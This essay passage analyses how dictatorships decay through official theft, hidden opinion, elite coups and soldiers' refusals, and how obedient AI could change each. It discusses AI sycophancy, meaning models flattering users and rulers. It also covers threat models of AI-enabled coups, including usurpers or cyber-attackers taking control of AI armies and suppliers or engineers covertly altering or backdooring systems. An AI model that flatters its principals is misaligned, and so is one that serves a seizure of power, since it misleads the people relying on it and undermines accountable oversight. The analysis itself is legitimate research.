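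Theft can stay at a tolerable level for decades and then destroy an organisation within a few years. *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick 1996) compares the end of the Soviet system to a bank run. Depositors leave their money in as long as they expect others to do the same. Once they see a queue, even those who trusted the bank have reason to join it, because the last in line may get nothing.

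Soviet officials controlled buildings, equipment and bank accounts that belonged to the state or the party. Suppose a local secretary can gain 40 by selling his committee's hostel now, after allowing for the risk of punishment. His career is worth 50 if the organisation survives and nothing if it collapses. Staying loyal is worth more to him as long as he thinks the organisation's chance of survival is above 80 percent. But each colleague who sells and escapes punishment lowers his estimate of that chance and makes selling look safer.

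Solnick's main example is the Komsomol, the party's youth league. In 1986 its leaders dropped the targets for recruiting members, and from 1987 they gave local branches control of their own money. By 1989 each level had almost completely separate finances. Local officials went into business, and the central committee put money into new banks and companies, partly to keep it away from the branches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Communist Youth League, Once a Haven for 42 Million* (1991), the league was by then running video salons that showed soft pornography, and had lost more than half its members since 1985. In September 1991 its delegates met in a Moscow hotel to dissolve it, and bargained in the corridors over who would get what.

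Johnson's *Spontaneous Privatization in the Soviet Union* describes how managers of state factories also used vague laws and the government's paralysis to take over property rights that had belonged to ministries and the party. China gave local officials much more freedom in these years too, but Solnick argues that its central government could still see what they did and kept its reputation for punishing them. A Chinese official who saw a colleague steal therefore had less reason to expect that everyone soon would.

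The final scramble in that Moscow hotel came after the failed coup of August 1991, so it was partly a result of the Soviet collapse. The separate budgets and private businesses came earlier, so they are better evidence that officials weakened the system from within. The collapse also had other causes, and Barnes (2011), in *Do We Have a Winner?*, notes that many scholars had come to blame the low oil prices of the 1980s. Cheap oil could explain why the government was short of money, but Solnick's account better explains why its staff stopped obeying it.

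### Why a feared ruler knows less

A ruler who frightens people into obedience also frightens them into hiding what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more power a dictator has over his subjects, the more reason they have to praise him, and the less he can learn from their praise. He cannot tell which of his generals are loyal and which are waiting for a chance to betray him. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore also buy loyalty by paying important supporters more than they could earn under anyone else.

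Ordinary people hide their views too. The economist Timur Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In a dictatorship, this usually means that people express support they do not feel. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window calling on the workers of the world to unite. He does not care about the slogan, but he could get into trouble for not displaying it. Each sign makes the regime look more popular, which puts pressure on other shopkeepers to display one.

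Preference falsification deceives the regime's opponents as well as its leaders. People who privately dislike the regime may think they are almost alone, so a government with little real support can survive for years and then fall within weeks when enough people speak out or refuse orders. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 percent said they had, a year earlier, expected such a revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

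Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people are hiding their views. In a list experiment, they show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half the participants see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used this method in China. More than 90 percent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments. Such estimates are imprecise, and some people may not trust the anonymity enough to answer truthfully.

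A ruler could learn more by allowing a free press, but his subjects would also learn from it about his failures and one another's discontent. If he relies on secret police instead, he has to share power with them, and they may tell him what suits them. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, call this the informational dilemma and use it to explain some disastrous decisions. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had popular support. The crowd jeered him, he fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. Earlier research by Egorov, Sonin and Sergei Guriev found that dictators with less oil tend to allow freer media. A ruler who lives on oil money has less need to know how well his officials are doing their jobs.

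### What AI officials would stop hiding

Obedient AI officials would have no use for a bribe or a stolen hostel. In the example from Sng's model, if officials took no surcharge, the ruler could raise his tax from 20 to 30 percent of peasants' income without increasing the total they pay. AI officials also wouldn't rush to seize the organisation's assets, because they would gain nothing by taking them before others did. Obedient AI would therefore remove theft by officials as a cause of decay, though the people who controlled the systems could still steal.

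Obedient AI would also help the ruler find out about anything that leaves a physical trace. It could compare every granary's records with rail shipments, weighbridge readings and satellite pictures of the fields. Even crude checks of this sort can expose misreporting. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about a third.

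AI that supervises human officials is less reliable than AI that replaces them, because the officials still enter the data and may be able to turn the system off. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, a Chinese system that searched government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, but it covered only about 30 counties and cities, and several had stopped using it.

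AI officials that report honestly might also obey more strictly. In 1959 provincial officials hid the famine from Beijing but sold grain back to starving villages. AI officials would have reported the famine at once. If the ruler had ignored them or told them to keep collecting grain, they would have collected all he demanded.

Perhaps the greatest benefit for a ruler would be no longer having to choose between a free press and a powerful secret police. AI investigators could collect the kind of facts that journalists publish and report them only to him, and they would have no ambition to replace him.

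### What citizens would still hide

People would still have reason to lie to an AI official, or in front of one. A model trained on what they say may reproduce their caution. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language models on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Wikipedia and the censored Baidu Baike. The word "democracy" was closer to "stability" in the models trained on Wikipedia and closer to "chaos" in those trained on Baidu Baike. They later named this the authoritarian data problem.

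Yang then tested whether repression makes AI less useful to the regime. He trained models to recognise posts that Chinese censors would delete, and found that the models were less accurate the more censorship and repression had come before. They did worst during crises, when people began to say things they normally kept to themselves. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. Data from outside China helped, but a regime that silenced the whole world would lose that source.

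Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues reached a more encouraging result for autocrats in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They compared records of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, because people protest more on fine days regardless of what their government has bought. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology.

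These findings are compatible, because a camera can identify a protester without revealing how many people at home agree with him. A regime can therefore get better at preventing protests without learning more about what people believe, and it may even know less. Some scholars think China's government has tolerated small protests over wages or land because they show where local officials are behaving badly. The government loses that information if people are too afraid to protest.

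Both lines of research began with older technology. Yang and Roberts's first models were tiny compared with today's, and Beraja and colleagues studied cameras that could recognise faces but not follow conversations. Later work suggests that larger models still have the data problem. Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025) found text from Chinese state media in a large public training set, and showed that extra training on such text made a model's answers more favourable to China's government. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere, and found that the Chinese models refused to answer more often and were less accurate when they did answer. A ruler who consulted the model he had approved for the public would therefore get answers distorted by his own censorship.

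Better models could also weaken preference falsification by studying what people search for, whom they meet and what they tell a chatbot, rather than relying on what they say in public. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examine six systems already in use, including China's police platform in Xinjiang, and find that combining government databases greatly extends what the authorities can do. They also find that the people who should check a system's output often don't, which would let its mistakes be accepted as facts.

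But people change what they say once they learn that the authorities are watching. If the police arrest someone for what he told a chatbot, his friends will start praising the government to their own chatbots, whatever they really think. A ruler who only wanted to measure opinion could avoid this by keeping his methods secret and never punishing anyone for the results, but using the data to make arrests would soon make it less reliable. Obedient AI therefore weakens this part of the dictator's dilemma but does not remove it.

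### Would AI flatter the ruler?

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but it may still tell its user what he wants to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and much of it comes from training. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

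The problem has continued in newer models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised users' bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct. The models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user had deceived someone. In experiments, people who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and trusted the model more.

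The economist Canice Prendergast described the same mechanism among human subordinates in a 1993 model, which Fan and colleagues apply to the Great Leap. In the model, a supervisor judges a worker's report partly by whether it matches the supervisor's own opinion, so the worker shifts the report towards that opinion even without threats. A rational supervisor in the model allows for this, so he loses information but is not misled in any one direction. Mao also allowed for exaggeration in the reports he received, but not nearly enough.

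A ruler could train his AI systems on facts rather than on his approval. He could reward a harvest forecast only after someone had weighed the grain, so that flattery would go unrewarded. This would be harder for a question such as whether the people support him, because he would have no honest answers to check the system's reports against. He would have to judge the reports by how plausible they sounded, and after years of hearing praise, he would probably believe the flattering ones.

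A ruler might also prefer not to know. If he disliked his AI adviser's reports, he could have it retrained in private, and every copy would then agree with him. When Mao purged Peng, other leaders at least saw that someone had disagreed.

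## Allies who turn against the ruler

A ruler's closest allies can remove him from power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts the autocrats who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through elections or hereditary succession. Insiders removed 205 of the 303 whose fall he could classify. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

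Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His count may understate how much rulers depend on their supporters. For example, he treats the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu as an uprising, but the crowds won only after the army stopped using force against them.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. He was on holiday by the Black Sea when the Presidium, the party's top council, called him back to Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev and others had spent months sounding out members of the larger Central Committee, and the head of the KGB supported them. They accused Khrushchev of making rash decisions and ignoring his colleagues. He gave in the next day, and the Central Committee voted to retire him, officially because of his age and health. He had survived a similar attempt in 1957 with Marshal Zhukov's help, but dismissed Zhukov a few months later.

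The Communist Party ruled for another 27 years after Khrushchev's fall. Regimes outlive their leaders more often than not, and in this case the ideology survived too. Brezhnev's leadership undid several of Khrushchev's reorganisations and largely stopped the public attacks on Stalin. Allies who can remove a leader can also stop him from abandoning the doctrine, which is what Soviet hardliners tried to do to Gorbachev in August 1991.

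### Why the bargain fails

Dictators promise ministers, generals and regional bosses a share of power and money in return for support. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that nobody can enforce this promise. An independent court strong enough to make the ruler keep his word would limit the power that he and his allies want to monopolise. If he breaks his promise, his allies can punish him only by rebelling in favour of someone else.

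Rebellion is a crude punishment because an ally who rebels alone will probably lose everything. In Boix and Svolik's model, each ally receives a reward for as long as the ruler stays in power. A challenger offers him something better, but he pays a penalty if he joins a rebellion that fails. If everyone knew exactly what the challenger was offering, then over a wide range of offers each ally would rebel if he expected enough others to do so, and stay loyal if he did not. But plotters have to talk in secret, so each ally has a slightly different idea of the offer. With that uncertainty, the model gives a single tipping point. An ally rebels if

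challenger's offer > share of allies needed × (ruler's reward + penalty for failure)

Suppose the reward is worth 10, the penalty is 30 and a rebellion needs half the allies. The challenger must then offer more than 20. If the ruler cheats and pays nothing, an offer of 15 is enough. Cheating makes rebellion more likely, but allies will still tolerate it if there is no challenger to join or the challenger offers too little.

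A ruler can take power from his allies in small steps. They may let each step pass because they are unsure whether a revolt would succeed, and after enough steps they can no longer threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and a ruler whom his allies can still check a contested one. Stalin and Mao both began as contested leaders. Few rulers become established, because any step may provoke a revolt, but those who do are usually safe from their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

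### How parties and councils help

Allies sometimes wrongly suspect a ruler of cheating. When money runs short, they cannot easily tell whether the economy is doing badly or he is keeping more for himself. A council that meets regularly under known rules lets them see the accounts and notice when he breaks those rules. Boix and Svolik found that dictators who governed with such institutions stayed in power longer and were less likely to fall in an economic downturn.

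A council works only while its members can still overthrow the ruler. Boix and Svolik predicted that dictators would abolish legislatures when the balance of power moved in their favour, and the data supported this. However, they measured that balance indirectly, using the end of the Cold War and how concentrated a country's exports were in a few goods.

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explains why a dictator can't keep allies loyal just by paying them. For example, a regional boss might be able to build a private militia. If he stays loyal and doesn't build one, he is weak and the dictator has no reason to pay him, so even a loyal ally has a reason to become dangerous. If he does build one, the dictator will want to buy him off, but the boss can take the money and rebel anyway.

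Magaloni argues that a dictator can make his allies less likely to turn on him by letting a party control appointments. A young official who is loyal to the party can then expect a minor post now, a better one in ten years and perhaps a ministry after that. Joining a plot would put that career at risk, and the dictator cannot easily take it from him. In her data on autocracies from 1950 to 2000, party regimes lasted longer than military ones, and those that allowed only one party lasted longest.

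The party may not fully explain why these regimes lasted, since revolutionary wars had also strengthened several of the most durable ones. A party's rules can also stop constraining its leader once he is strong enough. China's party replaced its top leaders on a fairly regular schedule after Deng, but in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms, and Xi Jinping has stayed in power.

### Loyal or competent subordinates

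A ruler who fears his allies can choose weaker ones. The economists Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators almost always end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. In an earlier model of dictators and their viziers, they suggested that this happens because a competent vizier is better at judging when a plot would succeed, and so is more likely to betray his master at the right moment. An incompetent vizier is safer, but he will also fail to notice other people's plots.

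An obedient AI general could be brilliant without being any more likely to betray the ruler, so AI would largely remove the choice between ability and loyalty for the posts it filled. But the ruler would still face that choice when appointing people to look after the AI. A loyal cousin who does not understand the systems could not tell whether someone had altered them, and an expert who could tell could also alter them himself.

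### How many allies, and at what price

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed selectorate theory to explain how many people a ruler must reward, and how well. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the winning coalition is the group whose support he needs. In Magaloni's summary, a ruler with a small coalition can keep its members loyal by threatening to exclude them as well as by paying them.

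Suppose a ruler has 100 million a year to spend and needs 100 supporters out of 10,000 eligible people. A challenger can offer each of them 1 million in the first year by giving away the whole budget. But once in power, he too will need only 100 supporters and may choose others. If he chooses at random, someone who helped him has a 1 in 100 chance of a place, and that chance is worth an average of 10,000 a year. Over ten years, defecting is therefore worth 1.09 million. The ruler can match that by paying each supporter 109,000 a year, and keep about 89 million a year for himself.

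The same calculation for other coalitions, with all amounts per year, gives:

| Supporters needed | People eligible | Pay per supporter | Total pay | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 55 million | 45 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 109,000 | 11 million | 89 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2 million | 10 million | 90 million |
| 5 | 10 | 11 million | 55 million | 45 million |

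A ruler can pay supporters less when more people could replace them. Reducing the coalition from 100 people to five saves the ruler almost nothing if the other 9,900 could still replace them. But if only ten people can do the work, five of them can demand as much as 5,000 ordinary supporters. Magaloni's objection applies here too, since an ally strong enough to seize power may do so however well the ruler pays him.

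### A smaller coalition

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free leaders from needing human supporters. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, their makers could train them to be loyal to one person or a small group. A president might also insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. If the designers never settled whether the law or his orders came first, the robots might obey an illegal order. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him.

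The argument assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategic planning, that robots will be able to fully replace soldiers, and that governments will give these systems real control. Forethought expects pressure to make AI obey the law and not only its leaders, but worries that a determined head of state, or a government rushing to keep up with a rival, could overcome that pressure.

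In Boix and Svolik's terms, an AI army would add to the ruler's own share of power. He needs allies only if that share is too small for him to rule alone. Once it is large enough, they cannot rebel successfully, and he has no reason to keep his promises to them. AI could therefore turn a contested autocrat into an established one without the years of purges that Stalin needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar point about the public, noting that a government cannot now do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its security forces, because those forces can overthrow it or let others do so.

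A ruler would want to depend on fewer allies because any of them might defect. Suppose he depends on 50 people, that losing any one of them would bring him down, and that each has a 1 percent chance of defecting in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none defects in 20 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 percent. With five such allies, it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

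But allies do not decide independently. In Boix and Svolik's model, each ally's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, and a lost war or a rigged budget may anger all of them at once. If the 50 always acted together, they would be no more dangerous than one man, and the ruler's chance of lasting 20 years would be 0.82. Rulers also rarely need every one of 50 allies, and can usually dismiss one disloyal minister and stay in power.

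A large coalition also gives the ruler some protection, because its members watch one another. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5 percent chance of informing the ruler, it has only a 36 percent chance of staying secret. If it needs two, the chance is 90 percent. So a ruler who cuts his allies from 50 to five has fewer potential traitors, but each remaining ally has more power and can plot more safely. He gains most if he can cut the number to zero.

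### The people who supply the AI

Even with obedient AI, a ruler would find it hard to manage without any allies, because somebody has to build the AI, supply its chips and electricity, and repair it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a government that relies on AI for critical operations may hand political power to the companies that control the AI, even if nobody intends this. The engineers may become the new ruling elite.

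An AI supplier can restrict what an army does without commanding any soldiers. Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the supplier can build refusals into a model, change the model's behaviour in an update or threaten to withdraw the service. Officers may be unable to find out why the system refused a request. In time they may plan only operations they know it will support.

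The United States military faced this problem in 2026. It used Anthropic's models for classified work, and Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It labelled the company a supply chain risk in February and began moving its work to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September. He called relying on a single model a mistake.

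The courts have disagreed about the label. In August a judge ruled against the government in a related case, and that ruling still stands (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its model to block work the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

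A ruler can learn from the Pentagon, which could change suppliers within months because it had several good ones to choose from. Wei and Shu recommend planning for such changes from the start. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, checks results and records decisions, and could swap the models it uses. In the table above, this corresponds to enlarging the pool of people who could replace a supporter.

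A ruler can also threaten a supplier on his own territory. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that during the dispute, officials raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the American government direct private production. A dictator, with no independent courts to restrain him, could take over the company, but he would still need people who understood its systems. Engineers working under threat might do the work badly or leave themselves a way into those systems.

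A ruler could do much less to a foreign AI supplier than to a domestic one. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The company restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. If a dictator's police had run on such a service, they would have been out of action for more than two weeks.

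The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, so most autocrats would depend on one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries protect themselves partly by using open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can download and run. No company can switch off a downloaded copy. A ruler who used one would still need chips, power and skilled staff, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) advises governments to find more than one source of each.

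A general in the old elite can arrest the ruler, but a chip supplier in the new one can usually only stop deliveries, and machines already in place would keep working for a time. The most dangerous suppliers would be those who could change the systems remotely, because they could give the machines orders as well as withhold help. AI might eventually do the engineers' work too, and a ruler who controlled every stage from the power station to the finished robot would need no suppliers. Until then, a ruler with AI would depend on far fewer allies, but they would be much harder to replace.

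### Allies who see it coming

A general who expects a machine to replace him may rebel while he still has an army. Suppose his post is worth 1 a year to him and he expects to keep it for another 20 years. A coup has a 40 percent chance of making him ruler, which would be worth 2 a year for the same 20 years, and otherwise leaves him with nothing. The coup is worth 16 on average and loyalty is worth 20, so he stays loyal. If he thinks the ruler will replace him in five years, loyalty is worth only 5 and rebelling is the better choice.

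A general whose troops are being replaced by machines has little reason to trust the ruler's promise of a palace and a pension for life, because nobody could enforce it once the machines are in place. This makes the old problem of power-sharing worse, since the ruler would soon be able to break every promise at once. A country could therefore be most at risk of a coup just before its army becomes fully automated.

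A ruler could reduce the risk of his allies turning against him by replacing people with AI slowly. He might start with clerks and border guards, or describe each new system as a tool for his generals. Each general might also hope that only the others would lose their jobs. And some rulers are already established autocrats, whose allies could do little even if they saw that they would be replaced.

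The allies could also ask for a share of control. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers. Forethought intends these rules to protect democracies, but a politburo could adopt them to protect its members from their leader. It could require several members to approve any order to use force inside the capital.

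Rulers and their allies have lacked anyone to enforce a deal between them, and obedient AI might fill that role. They could write down how they would share offices and money, and give an AI system the means to enforce the agreement against any of them. Neither side would then need to move against the other for fear of being cheated. This would make collective rule more stable than any human party has managed. It could also preserve an ideology if the agreement covered doctrine. But a ruler would accept such limits only while his allies were strong enough to insist on them, and everyone would have to trust whoever built the system.

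### The same systems in a usurper's hands

A ruler's rivals could use AI too. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. A defence minister who controlled even part of an AI army might be able to do the same. Like an heir with early access, he would not have to approach anyone who might report him.

An ally who turns against the ruler might not need an army of his own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a cyber-attack, unlike other kinds of warfare, can give the attacker control of the forces he attacks. AI soldiers would obey anyone who could pass himself off as their controller, whereas a human regiment would notice if a stranger began giving it orders.

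A ruler would also have AI guarding his systems, and it might detect an attack that a human secret police would have missed. Which side gains more would depend partly on how widely the best AI spreads. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because the technology moves easily across borders and partly because no government will be able to control it. The second reason does not apply to obedient AI, but the first does. A ruler would be safer from a coup than any earlier dictator if his AI were far better than anyone else's, but he might not be safe at all if his ministers could obtain equally good systems.

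Obedient AI would thus reduce the threat from allies if one person kept firm control of it, but increase that threat if several people could take control. It could also change what happens after a coup. Brezhnev kept the party in power because he needed its officials to govern, and they had helped him win. A usurper who took over an AI state would need neither the old elite nor its doctrine, so he could get rid of both.

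## Soldiers and police who refuse orders

A ruler whose allies stay loyal can still fall if soldiers and police refuse to use force for him. Between June 1989 and August 1991, communist leaders sent armed men against large crowds in Beijing, Leipzig, Bucharest and Moscow. Beijing was the only city where enough of the men obeyed to keep the leaders in power.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig gathered every Monday to pray for peace and then marched against the East German government. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed his regional party chiefs to prevent any further "riots". Hertle reconstructs the next day's events in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("Police methods can no longer deal with this").

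The city's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 men, including police, army companies, combat units of the Stasi (the secret police) and a militia of factory workers. Their orders were to stop a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they were to split it, surround the parts and arrest the leaders.

The police had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 set off shortly after six. At 6:35 Straßenburg got the interior minister's permission to protect his men instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's local emergency staff, then ordered the police to take no action unless the marchers attacked. Activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, and nobody attacked. Hackenberg telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask whether he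 should still break up the march at the main station. The march had passed the station by the time Krenz called back.

These commanders asked their superiors to change the order instead of disobeying it. The superiors were watching live pictures from Leipzig and could see no way to move so many people. The militiamen came closer to refusing outright. In five of their companies, only 40 to 58 percent of the men turned up. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month.

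### Bucharest, December 1989

The Romanian army first backed down in Timișoara, a western city where soldiers and the secret police, the Securitate, had been killing protesters. *Rewriting the Revolution* (Hall, 2009) describes how 200 soldiers went to a factory there on 19 December to force its mostly female workforce back to work. The women refused to work under armed guard and cornered the general who came to rescue the local officials. They wanted heating, underwear and chocolate for their children, and the young conscripts knew those shortages from home. The next day the soldiers let striking workers march into the centre, and the army withdrew to its barracks. An officer who later joined the revolution thought the generals had ordered the withdrawal, perhaps because they feared losing control of their men.

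In Bucharest, a crowd jeered Nicolae Ceaușescu, and that night security forces killed at least 50 demonstrators. The defence minister, Vasile Milea, helped direct those forces. The next morning, as columns of workers headed for the centre, he told his units to gather round their vehicles and hold their fire, according to army sources. That opened gaps in the cordons. Ceaușescu ordered him to call in more troops, and Milea died minutes later. A 2005 inquiry concluded that he had shot himself, perhaps meaning only to wound himself and escape his post (Wikipedia's *Vasile Milea*). State television called him a traitor, and more soldiers joined the crowd.

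His successor, Victor Stănculescu, said he had a doctor put his healthy leg in plaster to avoid taking part in the repression. He ordered the army back to barracks and put Ceaușescu on a helicopter. But the air force commander said Stănculescu also told him to prepare 300 paratroopers for battle in the square, so Stănculescu may have been waiting to see who would win.

The Securitate men inside the party headquarters had machine guns and plenty of ammunition. An army officer who was there believed they would have fought if Ceaușescu had stayed, but once he fled they had no one to defend. Hall says the two forces differed because the army had taken less part in the regime's activities and the Securitate had humiliated it for years.

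### Moscow, August 1991

The eight hardliners who tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. When he ordered tanks into Moscow on 19 August, the army obeyed. Crowds gathered to protect the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance.

Yeltsin later said that the KGB had ordered its elite Alpha Group to storm the building and capture him, or shoot him if he might escape. In his account in the Associated Press' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, superiors threatened about 20 of the group's commanders, one by one, with court martial and execution, but all of them refused. The KGB had planned the attack for six in the evening and kept postponing it until dawn.

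Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, also claimed to have refused, though every officer had reason to claim this once the coup had failed. According to The Moscow Times (2011), he said he had rejected an order to arrest Yeltsin on the first evening. But the next day he attended a meeting that planned the assault, and he later testified that he had thought the assault a dubious idea and kept quiet.

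Very few units changed sides. Yazov himself halted the troops during the second night, after his deputy told him how many people were defending the building. His officers had been willing to drive tanks into the city, but most did not want to use them against a crowd.

### Beijing, June 1989

China's leaders had already overcome refusal. On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, left his hospital bed to receive an order to bring 15,000 troops into Beijing and enforce martial law. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a translated transcript of his trial from Human Rights in China, includes his reasons for refusing. He said that battle lines were clear in a war, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". He told his superiors that they had appointed him and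 could dismiss him.

Xu nevertheless passed the order to his army by telephone. Torigian writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all. By then the leadership had replaced him, and the 38th went without him.

The army's first attempt to enter Beijing failed because crowds blocked the convoys. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes soldiers who sat stranded for three days while students brought them food, took them to the toilet and argued with them even there. Commanders worried that the men would waver and pulled them back to camps outside the city, where they spent more than a week studying Deng Xiaoping's speeches. On 3 June their commanders sent them back with orders to use any means to take Tiananmen Square by morning.

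One division commander stayed in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio was broken. But the leadership had far more troops than it needed. Wu (2017), in *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’*, counts more than 200,000, from four military districts, the airborne corps and the capital's own forces. The troops killed hundreds of civilians, perhaps more than a thousand. Rumours of mutiny did not stop the advance, though one soldier took extra ammunition in case he had to fight the 38th Army.

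Torigian thinks many officers obeyed because the party gave their lives meaning and Deng had great prestige as a veteran of the revolution. They also expected open resistance to bring worse punishment, on others as well as themselves. Deng also had two weeks to withdraw doubtful troops, try to win them over and bring in others, whereas Straßenburg had minutes to decide what to do with 8,000 men. A ruler with as many soldiers as Deng had can go ahead even if some refuse. Xu pointed out at his trial that he had not obstructed his unit's actions.

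### Does defection bring regimes down?

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They suggest that soldiers are more likely to change sides when the people they face are unarmed. Among larger nonviolent campaigns, 60 percent won over some of the security forces, according to Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of their later book. Such defections raised a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent, according to E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the same book.

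Campaigns with defections could succeed more often than those without them even if defection did not cause the success. Suppose 100 campaigns face weak regimes and 100 face strong ones. Against weak regimes, 80 percent of campaigns succeed and 80 percent have defections. Against strong regimes, both figures are 20 percent. Defection and success do not affect each other in either group. Campaigns with defections would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and campaigns without them 32 percent. Soldiers may also change sides because they can see that the regime is about to fall.

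Later tests have weakened the original findings. Holbein and Crabtree, in *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, report that some results contained errors that favoured nonviolence, and that others disappear after modest changes to the statistical model. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolence increases defection limited and mixed, partly because earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that nonviolent campaigns have also succeeded less often since 2001. Even a split in the security forces does not guarantee a good outcome for the protesters. Security forces split in Libya, Syria and Yemen after the 2011 uprisings, and none of these countries became a stable democracy.

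The order of events in individual cases is better evidence of cause. In Bucharest, Ceaușescu fled only after the army had stopped blocking the streets and the crowd had reached the party headquarters, so the army's refusal clearly helped to bring him down. In Leipzig the large crowd came first, and its size made the commanders unwilling to act.

### The danger of arming enforcers

A ruler who fears that his soldiers will refuse orders could build a larger and better-paid force, but that force might then turn on him. Svolik points out that a dictator's bargain with his enforcers is as hard to enforce as his bargain with his allies. If only the army can save him from a crowd, its generals can demand bigger budgets, immunity from the law and a say in policy. If, for example, it takes 30,000 soldiers to clear the capital and 3,000 to seize the palace, an army large enough to clear the capital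 has ten times the soldiers it needs to seize the palace.

Rulers have tried to guard against disloyal troops by using slaves as soldiers, or by keeping several forces that watch one another. Keeping several forces protected Ceaușescu from a coup for years, but it also made his army resent his secret police. In 1989 China's leaders relied on the army to save them, but they also took precautions against coups and mutinies. Wu devotes part of his book to these precautions.

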